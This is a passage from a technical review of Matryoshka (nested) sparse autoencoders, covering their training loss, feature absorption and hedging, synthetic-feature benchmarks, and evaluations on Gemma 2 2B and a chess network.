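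Embeddings may also be an easy case, because each vector summarises a whole text, and topics nest more neatly than what a chat model tracks from token to token. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption appeared even in SAEs with around 100 active latents per token. Those dictionaries had at most 65,000 latents, half as many as the largest ones for the embedding models, so Gemma's first-letter features might reappear at a larger size.

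## How nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries are trained

An ordinary SAE can have gaps in its broad latents because its loss measures only the reconstruction from the whole dictionary, in which narrower latents make up for the gaps. A nested SAE's loss also measures the reconstruction from the first few thousand latents alone, so gaps in those latents increase the loss. Nested SAEs are also called Matryoshka SAEs, after the Russian nesting dolls.

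### From ordered codes to nested dictionaries

The method descends from nested dropout, a technique for ordering the units of an autoencoder. The order is normally arbitrary, since swapping two units gives an equally good model. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) picked a random cut-off at each training step and dropped every unit after it. Early units were present more often, so they ended up carrying the most information. For a simple autoencoder with a linear decoder and perpendicular directions, they proved that the result is exactly principal component analysis, with the directions sorted by how much variance they capture.

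They also proved that ordering the directions doesn't make the summary any worse in that setting. The best three-direction summary of some data contains the best two-direction summary, so one ordered list gives the best summary at both sizes. Sparse dictionaries don't have this property. In the dog example, the best one-latent dictionary has a latent that fires on all dogs and the best two-latent dictionary doesn't, so a nested SAE has to be slightly worse than the best dictionary for at least one of the two sizes. Principal component analysis returns an ordered list for any data, including pure noise, so an ordered list computed from a network's activations isn't evidence that the network has levels.

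Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, replaced the random cut-offs with a few fixed ones. They trained an image classifier that turns a picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, called an embedding. It had to classify pictures from the whole list and also from the first 8 numbers, the first 16, the first 32 and so on, and the losses were added up. Each prefix was at least as accurate as a separate network trained at that size. Short prefixes often confused similar classes but got the broad category right. Separately trained small embeddings showed the same pattern, though they were less accurate, so most of the coarseness comes from having few numbers. Nesting puts the coarse and fine versions in one list.

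Such prefixes can follow a real taxonomy quite closely. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) reports that text-search embeddings trained this way, without any information about a hierarchy, have prefixes that track depth in a taxonomy of concepts. The result held for three models, with shuffled and reversed orderings of the numbers as controls. This result doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because Matryoshka training changes the network that produces the embedding and so creates the levels there. An SAE learns from the activations of a finished network that was never trained with a nested loss.

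Noa Nabeshima and Bart Bussmann independently applied the idea to SAEs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe two versions in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). One draws new cut-offs at random for every batch of data. In their toy model, it drew ten, favouring short prefixes and always including the whole dictionary. The other fixes the cut-offs before training, and they used it for their main experiments on Gemma 2 2B.

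### One training step

Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the list of cut-offs and $\hat{x}_m$ for the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents:

$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i w_i , \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2 .$$

The loss also keeps the small term that revives dead latents. If the SAE uses a sparsity penalty, the loss adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations for each prefix. With a single cut-off at the full dictionary size, the formula is the ordinary SAE loss.

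The main nested SAEs in the paper have 65,536 latents and cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. One training step takes 2,048 activation vectors and goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 latent activations for each vector.
2. With a target of 40 active latents per token, the BatchTopK rule keeps the 81,920 largest across the batch.
3. The decoder starts from the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, adds the contributions of latents 1 to 2,048, and records the squared error.
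4. It adds the contributions of latents 2,049 to 6,144 to the same running total, records the error again, and continues until it has five errors.
5. The step adds up the five errors and adjusts all the weights to reduce the sum.

The decoder uses each latent only once, so training five levels takes much less compute than training five SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues found that training took about 50% longer than for an ordinary SAE.

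Encoding and selection happen once for the whole dictionary, so the smallest prefix doesn't get its own selection. If the strongest latents on a token all belong to later groups, that prefix must reconstruct the token's activation from the offset alone. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so each latent fires the same way whether or not the later ones are present. An analyst can therefore discard the later groups and use the prefix as a smaller SAE.

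The same latents also have to work at every level, with the same strengths and directions. *SAE++* (2026) studies this constraint in a simplified linear version, where each prefix can reconstruct only what lies in the span of its own directions. It defines a mismatch between that span and the space of the concepts the level is supposed to capture. Since each prefix's span contains the previous one, a mismatch is likely whenever the right coarse description isn't part of the right fine one. For example, block spins are averages of the original spins, not a selection of them.

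The loss term that revives dead latents also needs adjusting. It normally trains them to predict the error left by the full SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) points out that a dead latent among the first 128 belongs to a prefix that leaves a much larger error, because the prefix has so few latents. Computing the term separately for each prefix gave better results, especially when few latents were active.

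### The cost of a hole

In the dog example, absorption lowered the ordinary loss. Suppose the dog latent comes first and the labrador latent second, with a cut-off after each.

On a labrador token the activation is $f_1+f_2$. If the dog latent fires, the one-latent prefix reconstructs $f_1$ but not $f_2$, so the squared error is 1. If the dog latent has a hole on labrador tokens, the prefix reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the token perfectly in both cases. Labradors are 2% of tokens, so the hole now adds 0.02 to the average loss.

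The hole still reduces the sum of latent activations, by 0.020 in the one-latent prefix and by 0.012 in the full dictionary, which lowers the sparsity penalty by $0.032\lambda$. A complete hole therefore lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63, whereas any positive $\lambda$ was enough under the ordinary loss.

A partial hole adds less error than a full one. If the dog latent fires on labradors with strength $1-\delta$, as in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the error rises by $0.02\,\delta^2$, while the penalty falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$. For $\lambda=0.1$, the best $\delta$ in this family of dictionaries is about 0.1, so the dog latent fires about 10% more weakly on labradors than on poodles. Nested training with this penalty makes the holes shallow but doesn't remove them.

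In a BatchTopK SAE, a hole frees one of the limited slots for active latents. This lowers the loss if another latent can use the slot to remove more than 1 unit of squared error on that token, summed over all prefixes. The one-latent prefix is also susceptible to hedging, which tilts the dog latent's direction slightly towards "labrador".

Nesting discourages absorption only when a cut-off falls between the two latents. If "dog" and "labrador" are both among the first 2,048, every prefix that contains one contains the other, and absorption lowers the loss as much as in an ordinary SAE. Random cut-offs protect more pairs, but protect each pair less. If a prefix that separates the two latents comes up on one training step in ten, the hole adds 0.002 to the loss on average, and latents close together in the order are rarely separated. This may partly explain why, according to *Attribution-Guided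 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, latents within one prefix can still be redundant or composed.

### Why early latents are broad and frequent

Latents in the first group contribute to all five reconstructions, and those in the last group to only one. The first group also has to reconstruct every kind of text with only 2,048 latents. The broad "dog" latent comes first because it reduces the error more on its own. Placing it first leaves an average squared error of 0.02 in the one-latent prefix. Placing the labrador latent first leaves 0.08, even if that latent points along both directions, because it doesn't reduce the error on other dogs.

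The effect on firing is large. Bussmann and colleagues trained a nested SAE with 36,864 latents and measured how many were active per token in each prefix. The first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32 active latents, so on average each fired on roughly one token in 100. The last 18,432 accounted for about three, an average of roughly one token in 6,000 for each latent. Firing rates formed distinct patterns by group. An analyst who didn't know the cut-offs might mistake these groups, which come from the loss, for natural levels of the kind that test 3 is meant to detect.

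*a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which accompanies a public release of nested SAEs for three Gemma models, describes a latent that benefits from nesting. It is one of the first 128 latents and fires, rather noisily, on prepositions and conjunctions such as "because". An ordinary SAE would probably split it up, because it co-occurs with so many other things.

However, the loss orders latents by how much error they remove, which depends on how strongly a feature is represented as well as how often it occurs. Suppose the network represented "labrador" three times as strongly as "dog", so that the activation on a labrador token was $f_1+3f_2$. Placing "dog" first would then leave an error of 0.18 in the prefix, compared with 0.08 if "labrador" came first. The labrador latent would therefore come first, and the later dog latent could stay inactive on labradors without adding error. Zhang and colleagues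 assumed that nested training aligns the first latent with the parent, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

Frequent latents aren't necessarily abstract. A latent for the word "the" is very narrow, but it would come early in a nested dictionary because the word is so common. Position in the dictionary therefore reflects how useful a latent is for reconstruction, which often, but not always, matches how general it is.

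### Changing the objective

If the nested loss produces the broad latents, weakening it should bring back the problems of ordinary SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the training at a time. They trained all the variants on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 200 million tokens, less than half as many as for their main SAEs.

The standard loss counts every prefix equally. In a variant, each prefix was weighted in proportion to the number of latents it added. With cut-offs at 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each. Shifting weight to the full dictionary made the SAE behave more like a flat one. The model predicted text from its reconstructions about as well as it did with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and better than with the standard nested one. But the variant did worse than the standard nested SAE on absorption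 and on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off a few latents can remove an unwanted association, such as the one between nurses and women.

In the standard version, gradients from the errors of larger prefixes also update the early latents. A variant blocked these gradients, so that each group learned without influence from later groups. The pressure towards absorption comes from the larger dictionaries, and the variant did reduce absorption when few latents were active. However, its reconstructions were less useful to the model, and it did worse at single-latent probing and at removing spurious correlations. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* offers an explanation from toy models, in which hedging and absorption distort the encoder in opposite directions, so a little pressure towards absorption can cancel some of the hedging in the early latents.

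**Number of levels.** With three groups instead of five, the model predicted text better from the reconstructions, but absorption and spurious correlation removal were worse. With ten groups, absorption improved slightly, but text prediction and the interpretability of the latents were much worse. The smallest dictionary also changed size, from 8,192 latents with three groups to 2,048 with five and 384 with ten, and this may explain the differences as much as the number of levels does.

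On smaller SAEs (about 16,000 latents), random cut-offs did about as well as fixed ones, with slightly lower scores on probing and spurious correlation removal. So the results don't depend on a few well-chosen cut-offs. This mildly supports the view that the network has levels, but we would also expect it if the loss created an ordering and any cut-offs would work.

The number of levels and their relative weights determine how close a nested dictionary is to a flat one. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tune these weights to better balance absorption and hedging, and they report that neither disappears. Some settings score best on a given set of benchmarks, but the activations themselves don't determine how much weight coarse descriptions should get relative to fine ones.

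### Where a level begins and ends

Researchers also choose the cut-offs, and their choices differ a lot.

| Nested SAE | Latents | Cut-offs before the full size |
|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues, main SAEs | 65,536 | 2,048; 6,144; 14,336; 30,720 |
| Bussmann and colleagues, three-group variant | 65,536 | 8,192; 24,576 |
| *a bunch of matryoshka saes* | 32,768 | 128; 512; 2,048; 8,192 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 4,096 | 128; 512; 2,048 |

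A feature that ranked about 1,000th in usefulness would be in the broadest level of the main SAEs but in the third level of the public release. The release uses small early levels to make the network's most frequent features easier to study, not because the network might have a boundary at those sizes. Kusupati and colleagues likewise chose their sizes by repeated halving, which they found worked better than even spacing.

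In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) removed the need to choose cut-offs by placing one after every latent. Latents within one group of a nested SAE can trade places without changing the loss, but their ordered SAE puts all its latents in a strict order. They prove that, under certain conditions, it recovers the true features sorted from most to least frequent. The proof assumes that the loss puts the most frequent feature first, which is right if the features have similar strengths but fails for the strong labradors above. In a simulation with 100 known features of similar strength, the learned order had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true order, compared with 0.12 for a nested SAE with five fixed groups.

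Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B from different random starts. The order of the latents was more consistent across runs for ordered SAEs than for nested ones. The latents in the ordered SAEs matched less well on average, although the early ones matched better. For test 2, this suggests that the early, coarse latents are more reproducible than the later, fine ones. But an ordered SAE only ranks its latents and doesn't group them into levels, so an analyst who wants a small dictionary still has to decide where to cut the list.

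Other training choices can remove the top of the hierarchy. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2, its collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, with a version of the nested loss to reduce absorption, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The training also penalized latents that fire very often. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. If the network had a feature present on a fifth of all tokens, such an SAE could not have a single latent for it at any level. The report lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve feature splitting.

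### Parents and children

The nested loss contains only sums of contributions, so the levels of a nested SAE need not form a tree. A later latent adds its direction to the running total whatever the earlier latents have done. In a tree, each labrador belongs to "dog", but a labrador latent may fire when the dog latent is inactive, or help correct an error left by a latent for something else, such as "yellow". No parameter of the SAE records which earlier latent a later one refines.

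An analyst who wants a tree therefore has to build it after training. To draw trees of latents for their children's-story model, Bussmann and colleagues compared separately trained SAEs of increasing size. They linked a latent to a broader one if the two fired similarly on the tokens where the narrower one was active, with a similarity threshold of 0.6. Some narrow latents passed the threshold for several broad ones, so the researchers kept only the strongest link to make the diagram readable. They caution that the trees help find possible cases of absorption but don't fully describe the network's structure. A tree drawn from one nested SAE would need a similar rule, and the analyst would again have to choose the threshold and decide whether to keep only one parent.

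## Experiments where the true features are known

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they can't check a tree of latents from the model against the right answer. They instead use synthetic data, where they choose the features, give each one a direction, decide which features depend on which, and train SAEs on the resulting activations. If an SAE then has no latent for a parent feature, it has missed a feature known to exist. These experiments can show whether a method recovers a hierarchy that exists, but not whether a language model contains one. A method may also do well on a synthetic tree only because the tree suits it.

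### A tree of twenty features

Bussmann and colleagues compared a flat SAE with a nested one, each with 20 latents, on a small tree of features. The root is always present, and each of the 20 other features can occur only when its parent does, with a fixed probability for each link. Every feature has its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. On average, 1.23 features are present.

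In the flat SAE, a parent's latent stopped firing whenever one of its children was present, and the children's latents pointed partly along the parent's direction. This is the absorption expected from the dog example. In the nested SAE, a parent's latent kept firing whichever child was present, and each latent pointed along one true feature and overlapped only slightly with the others.

The test favours nesting in several ways. The dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features. Twenty directions fit into 20 dimensions without overlapping, so there was no need for superposition. All the features had the same strength and no child was more common than its parent, so the nested loss put broad features first, as intended. This ruled out a labrador feature strong enough to come before "dog" in a nested dictionary. The published training details also include a control that steers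 the nested SAE's sparsity towards the true average of 1.23, but list none for the flat SAE. The flat SAE would probably have absorbed features anyway, but nobody could set the sparsity to its true value for a language model.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used a less convenient tree, in which siblings occurred together more often than chance. Flat SAEs again showed absorption. The nested SAE sometimes reduced absorption but didn't reliably capture which siblings occurred together. A matching pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, recovered the true dictionary. This was the paper's proposed method, so the tree here may have suited the proposed method too.

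Nested SAEs can also show a milder form of absorption that a yes-or-no test misses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes hard absorption, in which the parent's latent doesn't fire, from soft absorption, which affects how strongly it fires. Nested SAEs reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption, as we expected from the dog example.

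### Data without a tree

We need data without a tree to find out whether nesting helps only when there is one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0.

When all features were equally common, the nested, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE matched three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while a TopK SAE matched 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43% of the features and the other three found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. With nesting, the SAE found slightly more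 features of middling frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

So the nested SAE had no general advantage at finding features, and it probably succeeded on the tree because its loss matched the data. Every nested SAE has early and late latents, but no feature here was a parent of any other, so reading the order of the latents as a hierarchy would have been wrong for all of them.

### Trees among 16,384 features

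The largest of these tests is *SynthSAEBench*, whose data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. Siblings never occur together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma 2 2B, by the paper's estimate. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features.

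Nested SAEs matched the true features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Their latents detected individual features with an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the activations with the true labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not capture. Nested SAEs still matched the true features best when the trees were twice as deep, with two children per parent.

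This is better evidence for nesting than the small tree, because the features overlap, differ in frequency and outnumber the latents. The setup still favours nested SAEs, because their smallest prefix had 128 latents, exactly the number of trees. This may be a coincidence, since the public nested SAEs for Gemma also have a first cut-off at 128, but an analyst of a language model couldn't count on such a match. The reported variations change the depth of the trees but never remove them. The scores also average over all latents, so an F1 of 0.88 doesn't measure how well parents in particular were recovered.

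Surprisingly, when the strength of each feature varied a lot from token to token, the ordinary SAE with a sparsity penalty matched the true directions better than any other kind. The paper has no explanation for this, but part of the reason may be that absorption increases the loss more when the strengths of the parent and child features vary separately.

The paper acknowledges that the benchmark's settings are guesses. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how many belong to trees.

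### Feature hedging

An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent. *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues, is about how this shortage affects the latents the SAE does have, and the dog example shows the mechanism. As before, 8% of tokens have the activation $f_1$ (a dog that isn't a labrador), 2% have $f_1+f_2$ (a labrador), and the rest are zero. Now the SAE has a single latent, no sparsity penalty and an offset fixed at zero.

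Let the latent's direction be $w=\cos\theta\, f_1+\sin\theta\, f_2$, so that $\theta$ is its tilt from "dog" towards "labrador". The best strength on a token is $w\cdot x$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ on other dogs and $1-\sin 2\theta$ on labradors. The average error is

$$0.08\,\sin^2\theta+0.02\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $\tan 2\theta = 1/2$, or a tilt of about 13 degrees. Compared with a latent that points exactly along "dog", the error on a labrador falls from 1 to 0.55, and the error on every other dog rises from 0 to 0.05. The average error falls from 0.020 to 0.015. A small tilt always helps, because the error it adds on other dogs grows with the square of the angle, while the error it removes on labradors grows roughly in proportion to the angle. The latent therefore points slightly away from "dog", and more training data would not correct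 it.

The tilt depends on the fraction of dogs that are labradors, and would be about 32 degrees if half of them were. The direction of a broad latent in a small dictionary therefore depends partly on the training text the analyst chose, which makes it harder for two such dictionaries to agree.

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features and varied how the features were related. Feature 1 was the more common.

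| Relation | Feature 2 present with / without feature 1 | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | Feature 1 | Not needed |
| Parent and child | 20% / 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | None |
| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | Removes the mixing |
| Negatively correlated | 10% / 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | None |

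In the parent-and-child case, the latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent, as a 13-degree tilt implies. The penalty helps only with positive correlation, where the mixed latent also fires on tokens that have feature 2 alone, and those extra firings increase the penalty. A child never occurs without its parent, so mixing the child into the parent's latent causes no extra firings. Even with independent features, the SAE's offset included feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, the feature's average over all tokens.

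With two latents instead of one, the SAE separated the correlated features perfectly, so the mixing occurred because the SAE had too few latents. When a child feature occurs only with its parent, adding the second latent leads to absorption instead of hedging.

The tilted latent makes up for the missing labrador latent, much as the couplings in a coarse-grained magnet make up for the missing spins. The new couplings preserve the magnet's long-distance behaviour, but the tilt only reduces squared error on the training text. That doesn't guarantee that the network's behaviour is easier to predict from the tilted latent.

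### Measuring hedging in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. If a latent has part of a missing feature mixed in, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and made a copy with 64 extra latents. They then trained both on another 250 million tokens and compared the decoder directions of the original latents. Absorption changes when a parent's latent fires but not its decoder direction, so it shouldn't show up in this comparison.

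Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two versions of latent $i$'s direction. The hedging degree is

$$h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert-\lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of $\delta_i$ that lies along the 64 new directions and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random ones. A positive value means that the old latents moved along the new directions more than chance would explain.

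In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. The layer and the number of active latents affected hedging much less than dictionary size did.

In one example, a new latent responded to links to CSS files (which set a web page's appearance) in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to these and other resources. This fits a parent latent losing a component along its child's direction.

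The trend with width is more convincing than the claim that hedging never reaches zero. New latents learn directions along which the activations vary, and incidental drift in the old latents would tend to follow those directions too, so random directions may be too weak a baseline. The size of $h$ also depends on how many latents the researchers add.

### Why the inner levels of a nested SAE suffer

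The early prefixes of a nested SAE are in effect small SAEs, and prefixes of 128 or 2,048 latents fall in the range where hedging was worst. Chanin and colleagues conclude that nested SAEs reduce absorption but hedge more.

The dog example shows how the trade works. Give the SAE a second latent for labradors and a cut-off after each latent, and multiply the error of the one-latent prefix by a weight $\beta$. On a labrador, the second latent can repair whatever the tilted dog latent gets wrong. On another dog it can't, because it would have to fire with a negative strength, so the full dictionary also bears the cost of the tilt. The best tilt then satisfies

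$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{\beta}{2(1+\beta)}.$$

With the standard weight $\beta=1$, the tilt is 7 degrees, about half that of the single-latent SAE. It returns to 13 degrees as $\beta$ grows without limit, which is equivalent to blocking the influence of later latents on earlier ones. With $\beta=0$ the tilt disappears, but the loss becomes the ordinary SAE loss, and any sparsity penalty brings back absorption.

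Chanin and colleagues proposed choosing the weights so that the two distortions cancel, and called the result a balance Matryoshka SAE. They tested it on a parent with three children, each present 15% of the time the parent was. A weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect dictionary. They started training from the correct dictionary, so the result shows that the dictionary stays roughly correct under this loss, but not that an SAE would find it from a random start. When they changed the children's frequencies to 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight worked for all three. At the best weight, 0.17, the parent's latent still contained a little of the most common child and had a slight hole for the rarest.

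On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues made the weight of each level a fixed multiple of the weight of the next larger one. A multiple of 0.75, which gives the smallest of five levels about a third of the weight of the full dictionary, beat both flat and standard nested SAEs on probing, feature splitting, and a test of whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. But scores on spurious correlation removal, which should measure much the same thing as that last test, improved with weights closer to the standard nested ones. They can't explain the disagreement, so 0.75 is hard to defend as the right setting for anything beyond the tests where it did better.

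### Coastlines and sparse parity

The measured length of a coastline grows as the ruler gets shorter. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of features similarly grows with dictionary size. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons to determine whether the number of ones is odd or even in each of three groups of four bits, which limits how many meaningful features the network can need. They then trained flat SAEs with between 32 and 1,024 latents on the network's activations.

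Instead of counting latents, they computed a number of effective features. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation over all samples, the number is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four latents with equal shares give $F=4$. Splitting one of them into equal halves raises $F$ to about 4.8, while adding a latent with a share of one in 10,000 hardly changes it.

With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising over the whole range of dictionary sizes. Bereska and colleagues attribute this rise to SAEs dividing single features into arbitrary pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

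The plateau is the kind of stopping point that test 3 is meant to detect, and it shows that splitting doesn't have to go on forever in a trained network. But whether it appears depends on the penalty. Dorrell's stopping rule for ideal dictionaries predicts something similar, since extra latents stop helping once every activation is reconstructed to within a distance set by the penalty. Bereska and colleagues call a penalty of 0.1 or more proper regularization, but the main evidence for this is the plateau itself, and for a language model there would be no known task to check it against. They advise comparing counts only between networks measured with identical settings.

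The measure could also miss a real fine level. Rare latents add almost nothing to $F$, so a dictionary could keep gaining rare, narrow latents while $F$ barely changed. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents fired but $F$ was only 5,600. The parity experiment also tracked only a single total, so it can't show whether any of the features were broader versions of others.

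### A phase diagram in which nothing is recovered

The theory of absorption describes the dictionary with the lowest loss, which training might not reach. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested what flat SAEs learn from parent-child data. A phase diagram shows which outcome occurs under which conditions. The expected outcomes were recovery of every true feature and merging, in which one latent points along a blend of two features.

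The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. The diagram's three axes were nesting (the share of pairs in which the second feature could occur only with the first), the sparsity penalty, and the dictionary size. Plascencia ran 200 fits under the exact protocol of a published open problem, covering ten of its 165 combinations of settings. Another 3,300 fits with a faster, more common optimizer covered all 165.

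No fit recovered all the features, and none contained a merged latent. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but most of their latents did not resemble any true feature. In the 200 main fits, the median similarity between a feature and its closest latent was usually between 0.5 and 0.7, and the SAEs had 10 to 28 times too many latents active. In one setting, an average sample contained only eight features but activated about 123 of the 256 latents. Doubling the training time at the best-aligned 256-latent setting changed almost nothing.

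Nesting made little difference. At the strongest penalty, the median similarity fell from 0.58 when no pairs were nested to 0.47 when all were. Nested children were also rarer, occurring on one sample in 1,024 compared with one in 32 for ordinary features, and Plascencia points out that this alone could explain the decline.

The missing merges don't refute the absorption proof. The proof concerns two features and an ideal encoder, and training took these SAEs to a different solution. The result does weaken any argument that assumes an analyst will get the lowest-loss dictionary. Plascencia trained no nested SAEs, so the result doesn't bear on them directly, but if latents don't correspond to features, nesting can do little to organise them.

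Crowding, the number of features present at once relative to the number of dimensions, may explain part of the difference between these experiments. It was 12% in Plascencia's data and 20% in that of Korznikov and colleagues, where most SAEs failed. It was 6% in the small tree and 4% in *SynthSAEBench*, where nested SAEs did well. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK SAEs succeeded on the most crowded data when all features were equally common. Nobody knows how crowded a language model's activations are, so it isn't clear which of these results apply to language models.

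### Chess and labelled text

Board games are a compromise between synthetic data and language models. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained SAEs on networks that had learned only chess or Othello. The exact board state is known at every move, and simple classifiers can read many of its properties from the activations. The study scored SAEs on how well individual latents match a list of board properties (coverage) and how well the latents together reconstruct the board.

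Bussmann and colleagues ran both tests on the chess network and found no clear advantage for nested SAEs. Nested SAEs did about as well as four kinds of flat SAE with up to about 150 active latents, and slightly worse with more. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the chess network has only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a large share of its capacity. That could explain the worse results above 150 active latents, but not the similar results below 150, where every method got its best scores.

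The tie is some evidence that nesting helps less when the data don't come from a tree designed for the test. It isn't strong evidence against levels in the chess network, because neither score measures whether a broad property keeps its own latent alongside narrower ones. A list of board properties also describes the game, and the network may group positions in ways that no chess player would think to include.

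The same limit applies to text with known categories. Peng and colleagues took three labelled hierarchies (word prefixes, cities and living species) and looked for the single latent that best detected each category in their embedding models. Detection, averaged over the categories at each level, generally improved as the dictionary grew from 512 latents and was best at around 65,000 or 131,000. Unlike the chess scores, this tests broad and narrow categories separately, and it suggests that large flat dictionaries can represent both. But the labels come from people, so a latent that detects "mammal" shows that the activations separate mammals from other animals, but it doesn't show that the network uses the category.

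## Tests of nested dictionaries on language models

Researchers have no known set of features to check a language model's SAEs against, as they do with board positions in chess, so they rely on indirect tests. These tests address two claims about nested SAEs. The first is that they are better tools than flat SAEs, with latents that are more dependable for finding or removing a concept. The second is that their levels are real, meaning that the small dictionary inside the large one is a coarser description of the same network. Most of the published evidence is about the first claim.

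### Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues ran the main study on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained five nested SAEs on 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. Each had 65,536 latents and the five nested sizes described earlier, and their average L0 ranged from 20 to 320. They compared these with six flat designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, and the less common Gated and P-Annealing. They trained all the SAEs on the same data in the same order.

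Nested training made reconstruction slightly worse. At an L0 of 40, the nested SAE explained 70% of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE 72%, so the nested SAE's squared error was about 7% higher. At larger L0s, the network predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that nested SAEs learn features closer to the ones the network uses. The variance they miss may also lie along directions that hardly affect the output, in which case the similar predictions would not be evidence about the quality of their latents.

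The largest differences came from the first-letter test for absorption. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The nested SAE needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. An analyst looking for "begins with S" would therefore find a single latent in the nested SAE that rarely fails to fire on such words, and several latents in the BatchTopK SAE that often fail to.

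Bussmann and colleagues also measured how much information the latents share. They trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of each SAE in a smaller pair with 36,864 latents, with a quarter as many meta-latents, about four of them active at a time. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the flat SAE's directions and 42% in the nested one's. A meta-SAE could explain about 25% just by copying a quarter of the directions, so above that baseline the nested SAE has a little over half as much shared structure as the flat one. Shared structure grew with dictionary size in flat SAEs and stayed roughly constant in nested ones. We would expect this if nesting reduces absorption, because absorption puts part of a broad feature into each narrow latent's direction.

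### Finding and removing concepts

Three further tests measure whether the latents are useful for practical tasks.

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, covering professions, sentiment, language, code and news. For each question, the researchers average every latent's activation over a text, then train a classifier on only the most informative latent. High accuracy means one latent captures the concept. Nested SAEs scored higher than BatchTopK SAEs at every L0, and higher than all the rivals when few latents were active.

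Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data. For example, it might learn to recognise nurses from examples in which every nurse is a woman and everyone else is a man, so it can succeed by detecting gender. Researchers then switch off the latents most associated with gender. On balanced data, the biased classifier is less accurate than an unbiased one, and the score is the share of this gap that switching off the latents closes.

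Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. The researchers switch off the latents that matter most to one classifier and compare its drop in accuracy with the average drop of the others. A large difference means that the SAE separates the professions. Nested SAEs scored considerably higher than all six rivals on both of these removal tests.

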